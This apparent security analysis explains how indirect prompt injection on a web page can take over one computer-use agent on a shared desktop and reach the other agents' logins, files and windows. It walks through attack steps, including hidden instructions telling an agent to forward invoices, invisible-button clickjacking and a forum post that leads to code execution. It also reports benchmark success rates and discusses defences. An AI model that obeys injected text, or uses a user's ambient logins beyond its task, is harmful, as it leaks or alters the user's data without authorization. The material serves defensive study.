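# Prompt injection in shared virtual desktops: how one compromised computer-use agent can expose the others

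## Computer-use agents and the ways they share a machine

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes, or by driving a browser directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies offer such agents, and people use them to fill in forms, copy figures between programs, test software and handle email. An agent reads whatever is on the screen, so anyone who can put text there can try to give it instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the agent opens a web page, email or document for information and follows instructions contained in it. An agent is compromised when it is carrying out an attacker's instructions, whether or not the attacker has broken any software on the machine.

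Several agents can now run at once on a single real or virtual machine (a shared desktop), although discussions of prompt injection usually assume one agent working for one person. Agents on a shared desktop may use the same resources, such as a clipboard, a downloads folder and a browser with many open logins, so a malicious page that takes over one agent may also expose the others' work. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows such an attack from the malicious page to the other agents' work, so much of what can be said about how much an attacker would get has to come from how the products work.

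### The agent's loop

OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes a computer-use agent's loop in five steps. The developer's program, called the harness, sends the model a task with the computer tool enabled. The model returns a list of actions, such as clicking or typing. The harness inspects the list and runs the actions in order, then sends the model a screenshot of the updated screen. The cycle repeats until the model stops returning actions. The model never operates the machine directly, so any restriction that doesn't depend on the model's judgement has to be enforced by the harness or a layer below it.

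Computer-use agents no longer take in only screenshots. Operating systems keep an accessibility tree for each application, a structured list of its buttons, text fields and labels that lets screen readers serve blind users. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, loads this tree into the model's context and falls back on screenshots and coordinates when necessary. Cua, an open-source platform for computer use, works similarly. Its driver, the layer between the harness and the operating system, returns the tree and a picture of the window in one call. The agent first tries to press the button through the accessibility interface, which doesn't move the pointer. If that fails, it clicks at a pixel, and the driver brings the window to the front only as a last resort. The driver also has separate tools for web pages that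 act on the structure of the page.

Computer-use agents can also use tools other than the screen. *Computer-Use 2.0* (Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt, 2026) describes an agent that changes a setting and sees nothing happen. An agent confined to the screen can only take another screenshot and try clicking again. One that also has a command line can read the error log, repair the configuration file, restart the program and check the result in the window. The command line clearly makes the agent more capable, but an attacker who takes over the agent through a web page can use it too, if the harness doesn't restrict it.

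An agent without accounts can do little more than read public pages. OpenAI's *use your computer with codex* recommends tasks that normally require someone's login: updating a system of record, or drafting a reply after checking the context in a few different apps. In *three ways codex can use a computer*, jxnlco (2026), a practitioner, uses Codex's built-in browser for public pages and keeps Chrome for signed-in sites, because the logins are already there. *Computer Use*, OpenAI's manual page for this Codex feature, warns that the agent can act on pages where the user is already signed in, and that the site may treat its clicks as the user's own.

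Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for the power a program gets from the account it runs under, without anyone granting it that power for the task. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* (2025) objects to agents having this authority because they inherit the user's full privileges, which people rarely share even with other people they trust.

### Three agents and two kinds of session

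Suppose a company runs three agents on one virtual desktop with an unremarkable set-up. Agent A researches suppliers on the open web, Agent B works in a web-based payroll system, and Agent C handles email. All three run under one operating-system account and use one browser, each in its own window. An employee has signed in to payroll and the mailbox so that B and C can start work.

The word "session" has two meanings here. A desktop session is one login to an operating system, with its own screen, input, clipboard and running programs. A web session is a signed-in state at a website. The browser normally proves that state with a session token, a secret (often a cookie) that the website accepts in place of a fresh login. The browser keeps the token in its browser profile, together with saved passwords, extensions and history.

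The payroll login shows how a desktop session differs from a web session. The employee logs in to the virtual desktop, which starts a desktop session. She then opens the browser and signs in to payroll with a password and a code from her phone, which starts a web session. If she logs out of the payroll site, agent B gets a login page, while A and C can keep working. If she signs out of the desktop instead, all three agents lose their windows, but the payroll site may not receive a logout request. The web session's token can remain in the browser profile on the disk, and the site will accept it until it expires or someone revokes it.

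A desktop session is also narrower than an operating-system account, since one account can have programs running in several sessions. On Windows, a program started over SSH, a remote command line, typically runs in Session 0, which is for background services and has no visible desktop. Cua's *Process model* explains that a driver started there cannot see or operate the user's windows, so Cua runs a second process inside the interactive session and passes requests to it. Separate desktop sessions keep screens and input apart, but two programs under the same account can ordinarily still open the same files.

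### Four arrangements

The company could put its three agents together in any of these ways:

1. Several agents in one desktop session. They have the same screen, clipboard and files, and often the same browser.
2. Several operating-system accounts on one machine. Each agent has a login of its own, and the operating system keeps their files and windows apart.
3. One machine lent to agents in turn. This is an agent pool: A finishes, and B gets the machine that A had.
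4. Separate machines that use common services or accounts, such as one mailbox or one shared drive.

In the example, all three agents share one desktop session. If each had a separate account, the operating system would block some access between them. Cua's *Run in a VM, over SSH, or in a sandbox* describes a small instance of this on Windows, where the channel through which programs reach the driver is private to the account that started it. Another account that tries to use the channel gets an "Access is denied" error. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* would make this separation the general rule and treat every agent as a distinct user of the computer. Microsoft's agent workspace for Windows is based on a similar idea.

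Pools of machines are common where agents do many short jobs. Bonacci and colleagues describe Cua's pool, which keeps a few machines booted and ready. Each job claims a machine and releases it when finished. The pool then restarts the machine into a clean state and offers it again. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents also lends out cloud PCs. Agents in a pool need not run at the same time, so the risk of one exposing another comes from whatever the restart fails to remove.

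Running agents on separate machines mostly protects their files and screens from one another. Amazon, for example, now offers its WorkSpaces hosted desktops to agents. But Anthropic cautions users of its cloud sessions that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, not what Claude reads or does. An agent in the cloud can still read email and documents through connected apps, and act through them. Some platforms also add shared storage. Cua lists a versioned volume shared by all its Spaces (desktops made for agents) and all the agents in them. If A can write to that volume and B reads from it, A can pass content to B even though they run on separate machines.

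### Why operators share

Until the spring of 2026, each agent usually ran in its own isolated desktop, for reasons that had little to do with security. *Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) points out that a desktop has one cursor, one keyboard and one focused window, so people couldn't use their laptops while an agent was running on them. Cua therefore recommended virtual machines and containers, which let users keep working and also kept the agent away from their files and logins. Once developers found ways to deliver clicks to a background window, the original reason for the virtual machine was gone. Because the isolation had been, to a fair extent, a by-product, it was easy to lose without noticing.

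Giving each agent its own virtual machine takes time and memory. In the tutorial for its hosted desktops, Cua tells users that the first run can take several minutes while the system provisions the machine. In a training run, as Bonacci and colleagues note, an expensive graphics processor may sit idle while the machine boots. The desktop in Cua's tutorial has four processors and 4,096 megabytes of memory, so three agents on separate machines would use twelve processors and about 12 gigabytes, when one machine might have been enough. Those are the tutorial's settings, not a measured minimum, but machines of any size add up in the same way. Operators can avoid the wait by keeping machines warm, but they may then pay for machines that nobody is using. Cua's founder writes in a post reproduced by HN Showcase that giving agents computers "does not scale cleanly that way" and that agents will need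 to share hosts.

Existing logins are probably the strongest reason for agents to share a machine, because spending more money does not easily remove the need to sign in. Someone has to enter the passwords and answer the phone prompts on each new machine. Macs add an earlier step. According to Cursor's *Computer use and desktop sharing*, the manual for a coding agent that can run on a company's own machines, Apple requires a person to approve screen recording, and no management profile can grant it instead. Cursor advises granting the permission once on a template Mac, taking a snapshot, and restoring every worker from it. This is sensible, though a web login left in the template could be copied to every worker along with the permission. So even operators who separate their agents have reason to transfer existing logins, and Cua has a feature for moving a signed-in session into a sandbox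 with the user's consent.

### Parallel agents in Codex and Cua

The best-known product that runs several agents in one desktop session is Codex. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced on April 16 that Codex could now operate Mac applications with its own cursor, and that several agents could work on one Mac in parallel "without interfering with your own work in other apps". A MacStories reviewer tried it the next day. He asked for a summary of news from Slack, a social-media client and a feed reader, and Codex used parallel cursors to work in all three while he did his email.

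To use the feature, the Mac's owner gives Codex system permission to record the screen and to control applications. Codex then asks separately before it uses each application, and the user can answer "Always allow". At launch the feature ran only on macOS. By June it also ran on Windows, but jxnlco reports that Codex takes over the active desktop there, so only the Mac version could work in the background. In September, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* that Anthropic's Claude can also work in the background, and that it waits for the user to stop typing if it needs the keyboard.

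Cua has built multi-cursor desktops twice, on quite different foundations. Bonacci and DuPont (2026) presented the first, CuaBot, in February in *Announcing the First Multi-Player Computer-Use*. CuaBot gave each agent its own container with a complete Linux desktop and streamed the separate windows to the user's screen, where they appeared with coloured borders and cursors. The result looked like a single desktop shared by several agents. The containers did not fully isolate the agents, because the clipboard synchronised automatically between container and host. Cua no longer maintains CuaBot.

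Its successor, Cua Driver, came out on April 22, six days after the Codex announcement, and runs agents in the real desktop session. According to Bonacci's account of the Mac version, the agents avoid collisions because Cua Driver uses an undocumented part of macOS to post each click to one particular process, which leaves the pointer where it is. It sends keystrokes to a single application in much the same way. The ordinary way to simulate a click feeds it into the same stream of events as the physical mouse, so the pointer jumps. Windows and Linux versions with the same interface followed. On Windows, the cursor that the user sees is a picture that Cua paints in a transparent window over the others, and clicks pass through it. Bonacci and colleagues say that the coloured cursors are visual records and deliver no input.

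A user who moved from CuaBot to Cua Driver would have seen much the same screen, with several coloured cursors moving in several windows, but the agents no longer ran in containers.

### What a separate cursor does not do

Separate cursors keep two agents in different windows from competing for the pointer or accidentally typing into each other's forms. A security boundary has to hold even when one agent is trying to cross it. In its statement about parallel work, OpenAI promises only that the agents will not disturb the user. It makes no claim about what one agent can see of another's work.

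Cua states that all sessions share one screen, one keyboard and one focus, and that the label distinguishing one agent's session from another's "is not a credential". Bonacci and colleagues wrote in July that an agent's input stays within its assigned windows. According to Cua's current documentation, however, an agent specifies its target with each call, and nothing locks a session to a window. The window assignment therefore seems to be a convention that a compromised agent could ignore.

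Both products restrict agents through their permission systems. Cua's *Set permissions* describes a default mode that lets an agent observe, click and type in any window without a prompt, but requires a specific grant to attach to a logged-in browser profile. Operators can choose a stricter mode that limits the agent to a list of applications, files or websites, which it cannot expand. But Cua warns that a second driver running in the default mode on the same desktop can type into any window and so bypass the first one's website list. It also says that other code running under the same user is outside the permission boundary.

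Codex will not automate terminal programs or itself, because doing so could bypass its own policies, and it cannot approve security prompts. These limits are useful, but users approve computer use per application, and a browser counts as one application no matter how many sites are open in it. An "Always allow" approval also applies to future tasks, so it would presumably cover each of several agents working in parallel.

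On the company's virtual desktop, agent A needs access to the browser for its research. B's payroll page is open in another window of the same browser, and C's mailbox is open in a third. If the company relies on cursors and per-application approvals, only A's own instructions keep it out of those windows, and the model processes those instructions in the same context as the text of every supplier's page that A opens.

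## How a web page takes over one agent

Suppose one supplier's page contains instructions for any AI agent that reads it to open the mailbox in the next window and forward recent invoices to an outside address. If agent A complies, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. Three features define this kind of attack: the user has given the agent an ordinary task; someone who controls neither the user's request nor the model has put text or images where the agent will come across them; and the agent then pursues a goal that comes from that content and is not part of the user's task.

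### Jailbreaks, phishing and browser exploits

A jailbreak also uses text to change what a model does, but the attacker is the user, who wants the model to break its developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the rules may well allow the action. Forwarding invoices, for example, is ordinary office work when an employee asks for it. A model that usually refuses harmful requests can therefore still be easy to inject. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its safety report on that model, includes results for two other Anthropic models. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused almost the same share of openly malicious computer-use tasks (86% and 85%), but when injections reached them in a browser without extra safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

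Phishing deceives a person, usually to get a password. An attacker who injects instructions into an agent doesn't need the password, because the agent is already working inside the account. Anthropic points out that one malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, even if the attacker doesn't know whose agent it is.

A browser exploit uses a programming error to make the browser do something its designers forbade, and the vendor can patch that error. An injection needs no such error, because the agent only clicks and types in ways the software permits. Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops one website's code from reading another website's data. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, an injection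 on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The agent could cross the boundary that still stopped the attacker's code because its job requires it to see both sites.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks the program's authority tricks it into using that authority. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi et al., 2025) applies the term to agents that act with a user's logins. The website receives a valid request from a signed-in account and has no way to detect that a stranger's text prompted it.

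### The four steps

The attack begins when someone puts malicious instructions on a page, which rarely requires breaking into the website. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to places where users can write, such as forum comments, chat messages and shared files. The attacker doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do, but can guess from the page. People who send an agent to a thread about installing a program probably want it installed, so the attacker mixes the malicious instructions with genuine installation steps.

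Next, the agent has to read the content. Older agents often failed to navigate to the page, which accidentally protected their users.

The agent then pursues the injected goal instead of the user's, often only temporarily. The injections in *RedTeamCUA* present the harmful action as a step the agent must take before it can finish the user's task, and the agent can return to that task afterward. An employee who checks only the finished supplier comparison may find nothing wrong.

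Finally, the model returns harmful clicks, keystrokes or commands, and the harness runs them. Researchers usually count an attempt when the agent starts the attacker's task and a success when the agent completes it. If attempts are much more common than successes, the agent often follows the attacker's instructions but lacks the skill to finish the task. This is poor protection, because the next model will probably be more skilled.

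### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Databases once had a related weakness. They could run text that a visitor typed into a web form as part of a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database interprets the command before any data arrives. Language models have no equivalent step. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the supplier's page enter the model as one sequence, and every part of it can influence the next action. Developers do mark where each piece of text came from, and train models to give the user's words priority. The model processes these marks as part of the same input, however, so they reduce the chance that it obeys a page but can't eliminate it.

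Even if every piece of text were labeled perfectly, a harder problem would remain: agents have to follow some of the instructions they read. A form tells its reader to fill in every field, and an installation guide consists mostly of instructions. Liao and colleagues tested agents on ordinary tasks of this kind, which were installing software, changing settings and setting up projects with information from the web. An agent that ignored every instruction on a page would be safe from injection but unable to do these tasks. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose, and attackers write their instructions to look as if they do.

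An experiment by Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, shows how much this resemblance matters. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an inbox that contained malicious emails. The agent started on the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked for replies to the emails, but in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending something, so a request to send something looked like part of the job. If this holds for other models, agent C, which handles the company's email, would be easier to inject than an agent that only summarizes the same inbox.

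### What screenshots add

A program can strip suspicious code from a web page before a model reads it, but that does little about words in an image. A screenshot also doesn't show where each part of its content came from. A web page can draw a fake operating system message whose pixels may be identical to those of a real one. Jones and colleagues consider this missing information about origin a basic flaw in the design of computer-use agents.

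Attackers can also use text that a person would overlook, such as small or pale text. The attacks in *VPI-Bench* are in plain view, so its results don't measure how effective concealed text is. But concealment matters less when nobody is watching the screen, and people delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch. Cao and colleagues assume that the user has stopped supervising, and their most common attack is a pop-up advertisement that contains instructions.

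Overlays instead trick the agent into clicking something it can't see. Jones and colleagues built a blog page with a button for entering the blog and aligned the button with an invisible part of a different website. They asked Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent at the time, to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the only button it could see, and the click submitted a simulated payment on the other site, where the user was already signed in. Strictly speaking, the agent followed no injected instruction. It was trying to do what the user wanted, but the click had a different effect from the one it appeared to have. A safeguard that checks whether each action fits the user's task could easily approve that click.

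A similar gap arises because the agent decides where to click from a screenshot, and the page can change before the click lands. People face this too, but they see the change as it happens, while the agent doesn't see it until its next screenshot.

Reading the accessibility tree helps a little. Liao and colleagues found that agents using it could be harder to attack but could also become worse at their ordinary tasks. Codex and Cua's driver can give a model both the tree and a screenshot, so an attacker may be able to use whichever works better.

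### What the 2025 tests found

*VPI-Bench* has 306 test cases on imitations of five platforms: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. On the first three, the attack arrives in a pop-up; on the other two, it arrives in a message or email. In 71.6% of cases, the malicious task requires access to the computer's own files or command line. Cao and colleagues ran each case three times and used the majority verdict of three language models to determine whether the attack had succeeded. This verdict matched human judgment in 95% of the decisions checked.

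They tested two Claude models with Anthropic's computer-use software, which could reach the whole machine, and six models with Browser Use, an open-source framework that works only through the browser. Against the computer-use agents, attack success rates ranged from zero on the news site to 51% on the messaging service, both for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The browser agents were generally more vulnerable, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out every attack on the imitation Amazon site.

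Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's built-in defences, but their comparison can't establish that because the two groups of agents faced different test cases. The order also reversed on the messaging service, where 46% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's software and 17% with Browser Use. They have stronger evidence that adding a defensive instruction to the system prompt, the standing text a developer gives the model, lowered the attack success rate for some combinations of model and platform and raised it for others.

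Liao and colleagues studied attacks that start on a website and end in the operating system. They connected an Ubuntu virtual machine to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. They paired each of nine ordinary tasks with each of 24 malicious ones and made four variants of each pair, for a total of 864 examples. The malicious tasks steal local files, alter or delete data, or disable services. The researchers started most runs with the agent already on the malicious page, to test its resistance separately from its ability to navigate there. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

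GPT-4o, running with general-purpose software, attempted 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its computer-use tools completed 42.9%, and Operator completed 7.6%. Some attempts failed because the agents lacked the skill to complete them. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to steal files in about half of the relevant cases on the forum and the file-sharing site but never succeeded.

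All of these models are now old, but Liao and colleagues also tested newer ones on 50 of the tasks, this time starting from the beginning of the user's task. Half of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rate rose to 83% for Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable successor, because it no longer got lost or failed at the harmful task. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in 25 cases and carried out the attack in the other 25, bringing the rate back down to 50%. These rates overstate the average danger because the 50 tasks were the ones on which attacks had worked best before. But they show that greater skill can raise the attack success rate when resistance doesn't improve as quickly.

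Jones and colleagues at Microsoft report case studies but no success rates. They sort the dangers into seven classes, including deceptive interfaces, indirect injection, bypassed confirmation prompts and confusion over whether the user or the agent acted. They mostly studied Operator, but they reproduced the same classes of weakness on several internal systems.

Their most elaborate case began with a forum post that looked like a helpful tip. Operator followed it, installed a browser-based text editor that could write to local files, and used it to save configuration files. This led to untrusted code running inside Operator's container. The attack didn't need a memory error or special privileges, and each action looked fairly innocent by itself. OpenAI has since added mitigations, so the case is evidence of what an injection can lead to, but not of how Operator's successors behave.

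### Current attack success rates

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 contains unusually detailed figures for computer and browser use. In the computer-use test, Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and could practise on the same scenarios to improve its attacks. The browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack systems to find weaknesses, and allowed ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The table gives the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

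| Model | Computer use: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards | Browser use: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
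| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, Anthropic added probes, which inspect incoming content for signs of injected instructions. In the browser-use test, it added what it calls auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

The improvement since the start of 2026 is large. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February system card. On a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. For Opus 5, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in one of 14 scenarios, about 7%. The two tests may differ in their details, but hardly enough to explain the drop.

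A per-scenario success rate counts a scenario as a success if any attempt in it works, so it differs from the per-attempt rate. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, an attacker with *k* attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections, which Anthropic also reports, single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Successes evidently cluster in certain scenarios, where the model gives way repeatedly, while it resists in others.

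Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times. All of the successes occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked, so the average understates the risk for an operator whose agents do that sort of task. The true share of vulnerable scenarios is also uncertain because so few were tested, and one in 14 is statistically compatible with a share as high as a third.

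The browser result with auto mode is better evidence, since it rests on 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* interprets it about as favourably as possible. By a statistical rule of thumb, after no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be about 3/*n*, which here is 2.3% of scenarios. That calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the tested ones, and Anthropic notes that fixed sets of known attacks can give false confidence. But Anthropic's Shade attacker had advantages that real attackers usually lack, since they can't rehearse on the victim's exact task and may get caught if they try repeatedly.

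These results are for Anthropic's products with Anthropic's safeguards. A company that puts the same model into its own harness can't assume it has auto mode, and should probably start from the columns that show results without safeguards.

Comparing developers is harder. The Gray Swan benchmark, which the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes helped to build, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5%, and against three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, in 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic published these figures about its competitors and has an obvious interest in them. However, it tested Claude without additional safeguards and the other models in their public versions, which may include safeguards, so the set-up didn't favour Claude in this respect.

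OpenAI's own results show the same weakness to attacks in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and external content. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's figures as 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. If those are shares of attempts, indirect attacks succeed nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. Cross's account is second-hand, and a single percentage isn't enough to determine what a persistent attacker would achieve. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if that is true, the comparison of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 suggests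 that an operator may not be able to infer much from it about how the model handles malicious web pages.

Evidence on Google's models is thinner. PromptArmor claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists most published tests but isn't immune, though PromptArmor sells AI security services and gains from finding weaknesses. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains how the company tests the browsing agent in Chrome. The agent visits what look like real web addresses, but a proxy serves it synthetic copies of the sites. Google does this because a model that suspects a test may behave differently, so every rate in this section calls for some caution.

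In *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, Mascellino (2026) reported in June that the security firm LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Such a demonstration proves that an attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it would work.

### What the defences lower, and what they leave

Training targets the third step of the attack by making the model less likely to adopt the injected goal. It probably explains much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, since the gap appears even without safeguards. But a model learns from the attacks its developer has found, and these may be less varied than they seem. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from three universities used two automated attack tools against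 a small model, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. The model trained on the larger set was weaker. At worst, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. The researchers think the tool that found more attacks had mostly reworded a few tricks.

They then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks on these models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks. The models were small, so the exact rates won't carry over to commercial agents, but the commercial figures also show a low success rate for off-the-shelf attacks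 and a higher one for persistent attackers.

Content classifiers are meant to detect an injection before the model acts on it, but some perform badly on computer-use attacks. Liao and colleagues tested two published detection systems on their 50 high-risk examples, and the best variant detected 30% of the injections. PromptGuard, a stricter detector that discards any email or document it flags, blocked slightly more attacks than the retrained small model in one test that Help Net Security describes. However, the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks under attack, because the discarded documents contained information it needed. Every classifier has to balance blocking injections against letting through the content the agent needs, and an attacker can keep rewording an injection until it passes.

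Classifiers that check outgoing actions have an advantage here, because an attacker can disguise the injected text more easily than the action it is meant to cause. The quality of the safeguards also matters. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, the old safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. But some harmful actions look exactly like legitimate ones. C sends emails all day, and a classifier would need information about the company's business to detect that a particular attachment shouldn't go to a particular address.

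Confirmation prompts let a person stop an agent before it acts. Operator had two kinds, one that asked the user to approve important actions and one that paused when it detected a possible injection. In the 50 full-length runs by Liao and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 10% of cases with these checks, and in 42% when the simulated user approved everything. The detector stopped 30 runs, while requests for approval stopped three. The 10% rate applies only if the user refuses every harmful action the agent asks about.

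Real users are less careful. Jones and colleagues expect people who see many approval requests to start agreeing out of habit, and three agents on one desktop would produce more requests than one. The larger weakness is that a request for approval often depends on the model's own assessment of how serious an action is. An injection that makes a harmful action look routine may therefore prevent the request, and an attacker can split the action into small steps that each seem harmless. Operator never requested approval in the case of the invisible payment form. Jones and colleagues recommend that software outside the model enforce the checks, so that a payment always requires a fresh login, however the agent classifies it.

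Training and classifiers only make it less likely that a malicious page will add a visit to the mailbox to A's plan. Separating planning from reading would prevent this, because the model that writes the plan would never read the page. That model receives only the user's request. Another model reads the web pages but cannot act, and it returns its findings in a fixed form, such as a supplier's name and a price, which ordinary software passes along.

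The attacker would still control the values, however, and a false price or a substituted bank account number fits the fixed form. A computer-use agent can also rarely plan everything in advance, since it has to look at the screen to find a button or check whether a login has expired. Each time the planner learns something from the screen, some of the attacker's content may come with it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that preventing an agent from acting on the instructions it perceives undermines its purpose. The separation would suit A's supplier research, where the plan hardly depends on what the pages contain, but it would suit C's work much less well, because answering an email often means doing what the email asks.

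## What one compromised agent can reach

Better models and classifiers lower the chance that the supplier's page takes over agent A. If that happens, the damage depends on what A can reach from the company's desktop, which security engineers call A's blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the term as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before anyone has to make a new authorization decision. A payroll site that requires a new phone code before changing bank details therefore limits the blast radius, unless the employee approves the request. Instructing A to stay out of payroll doesn't limit it, because the login still works.

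### A map of the three agents

A permission graph makes the definition of blast radius more precise. *SoK* (2025), a survey of mismatches between trust and permission in agent systems, describes work that measures an attack's scope as all the resources a subject can access in such a graph. For a shared desktop, the nodes are agents, secrets, files and accounts, and the links between them are "can read", "can write" and "can act as". The blast radius is every node an attacker can reach from the compromised agent by following links, including any that open up along the way.

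Agent A can act as the desktop's only operating-system account, which can read and write the downloads folder and the browser profile. The profile holds the session tokens for payroll and the mailbox, and anyone with a token can act as the employee at that site. A can therefore reach the salary records, even though nobody assigned it any payroll work. More directly, A can click in B's open payroll window without touching the token. B and C have the same access, so at the operating-system level all three agents have the same blast radius.

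A compromised agent that can read the mailbox may be able to take over accounts that no agent on the shared desktop has ever signed in to, because many websites send password-reset links by email.

Agent A can also write a file that B later reads. This link is less certain because it exposes B's work only if B acts on the file. *Airlock* (2026), which proposes a way to contain faults among many agents, tracks authority and data separately. Authority passes down a tree from the agent that delegates a task to the one that receives it, while data passes sideways between tasks. On the company's desktop, the authority links show what a compromised A can do by itself, and the data links show which other agents it might misdirect.

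Authority is easier to limit, at least when one agent delegates to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives every resource a score between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the blast radius, and gives every agent a scope and a budget. An agent can use a resource only if the resource is in scope and its score fits the agent's remaining budget. Delegation can narrow these limits but never widen them, so a sub-agent's blast radius always lies inside that of the agent above it. The proof of this assumes that the infrastructure enforces the limits. Even if the company wrote a narrow assignment for each of its three agents, the browser would still accept the same commands from all of them.

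### Least privilege and ambient authority

The shared desktop breaks the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another of their principles, least common mechanism, advises designers to minimise the machinery that several users share and all depend on. A common clipboard, downloads folder and browser profile would all count as shared machinery.

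Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. The company has three agents but only one principal, the account they run under. If an agent changes a salary, the payroll site's records will show the employee's name and probably not which agent made the change. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list shared credentials among the reasons an organisation may fail to trace an agent's action to an accountable person.

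The account's power over payroll is ambient authority, so it applies to every click A makes, whether or not A's task requires it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the similar point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorized there.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an account of a year of internal deployments in which strict least privilege led agents to make decisions from partial information, while broad permissions let small mistakes do great damage. It recommends letting the agent read widely and giving a separate, narrower identity the power to carry out approved changes. This works better against accidents than against injections. An agent that can only read the payroll records can't delete them by mistake, but if it is compromised and can reach any outside website, it can still leak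 them.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about ambient authority at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, to record statistics in a file in the compiler's own directory. Staff therefore gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

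Each part of the system had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, with no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

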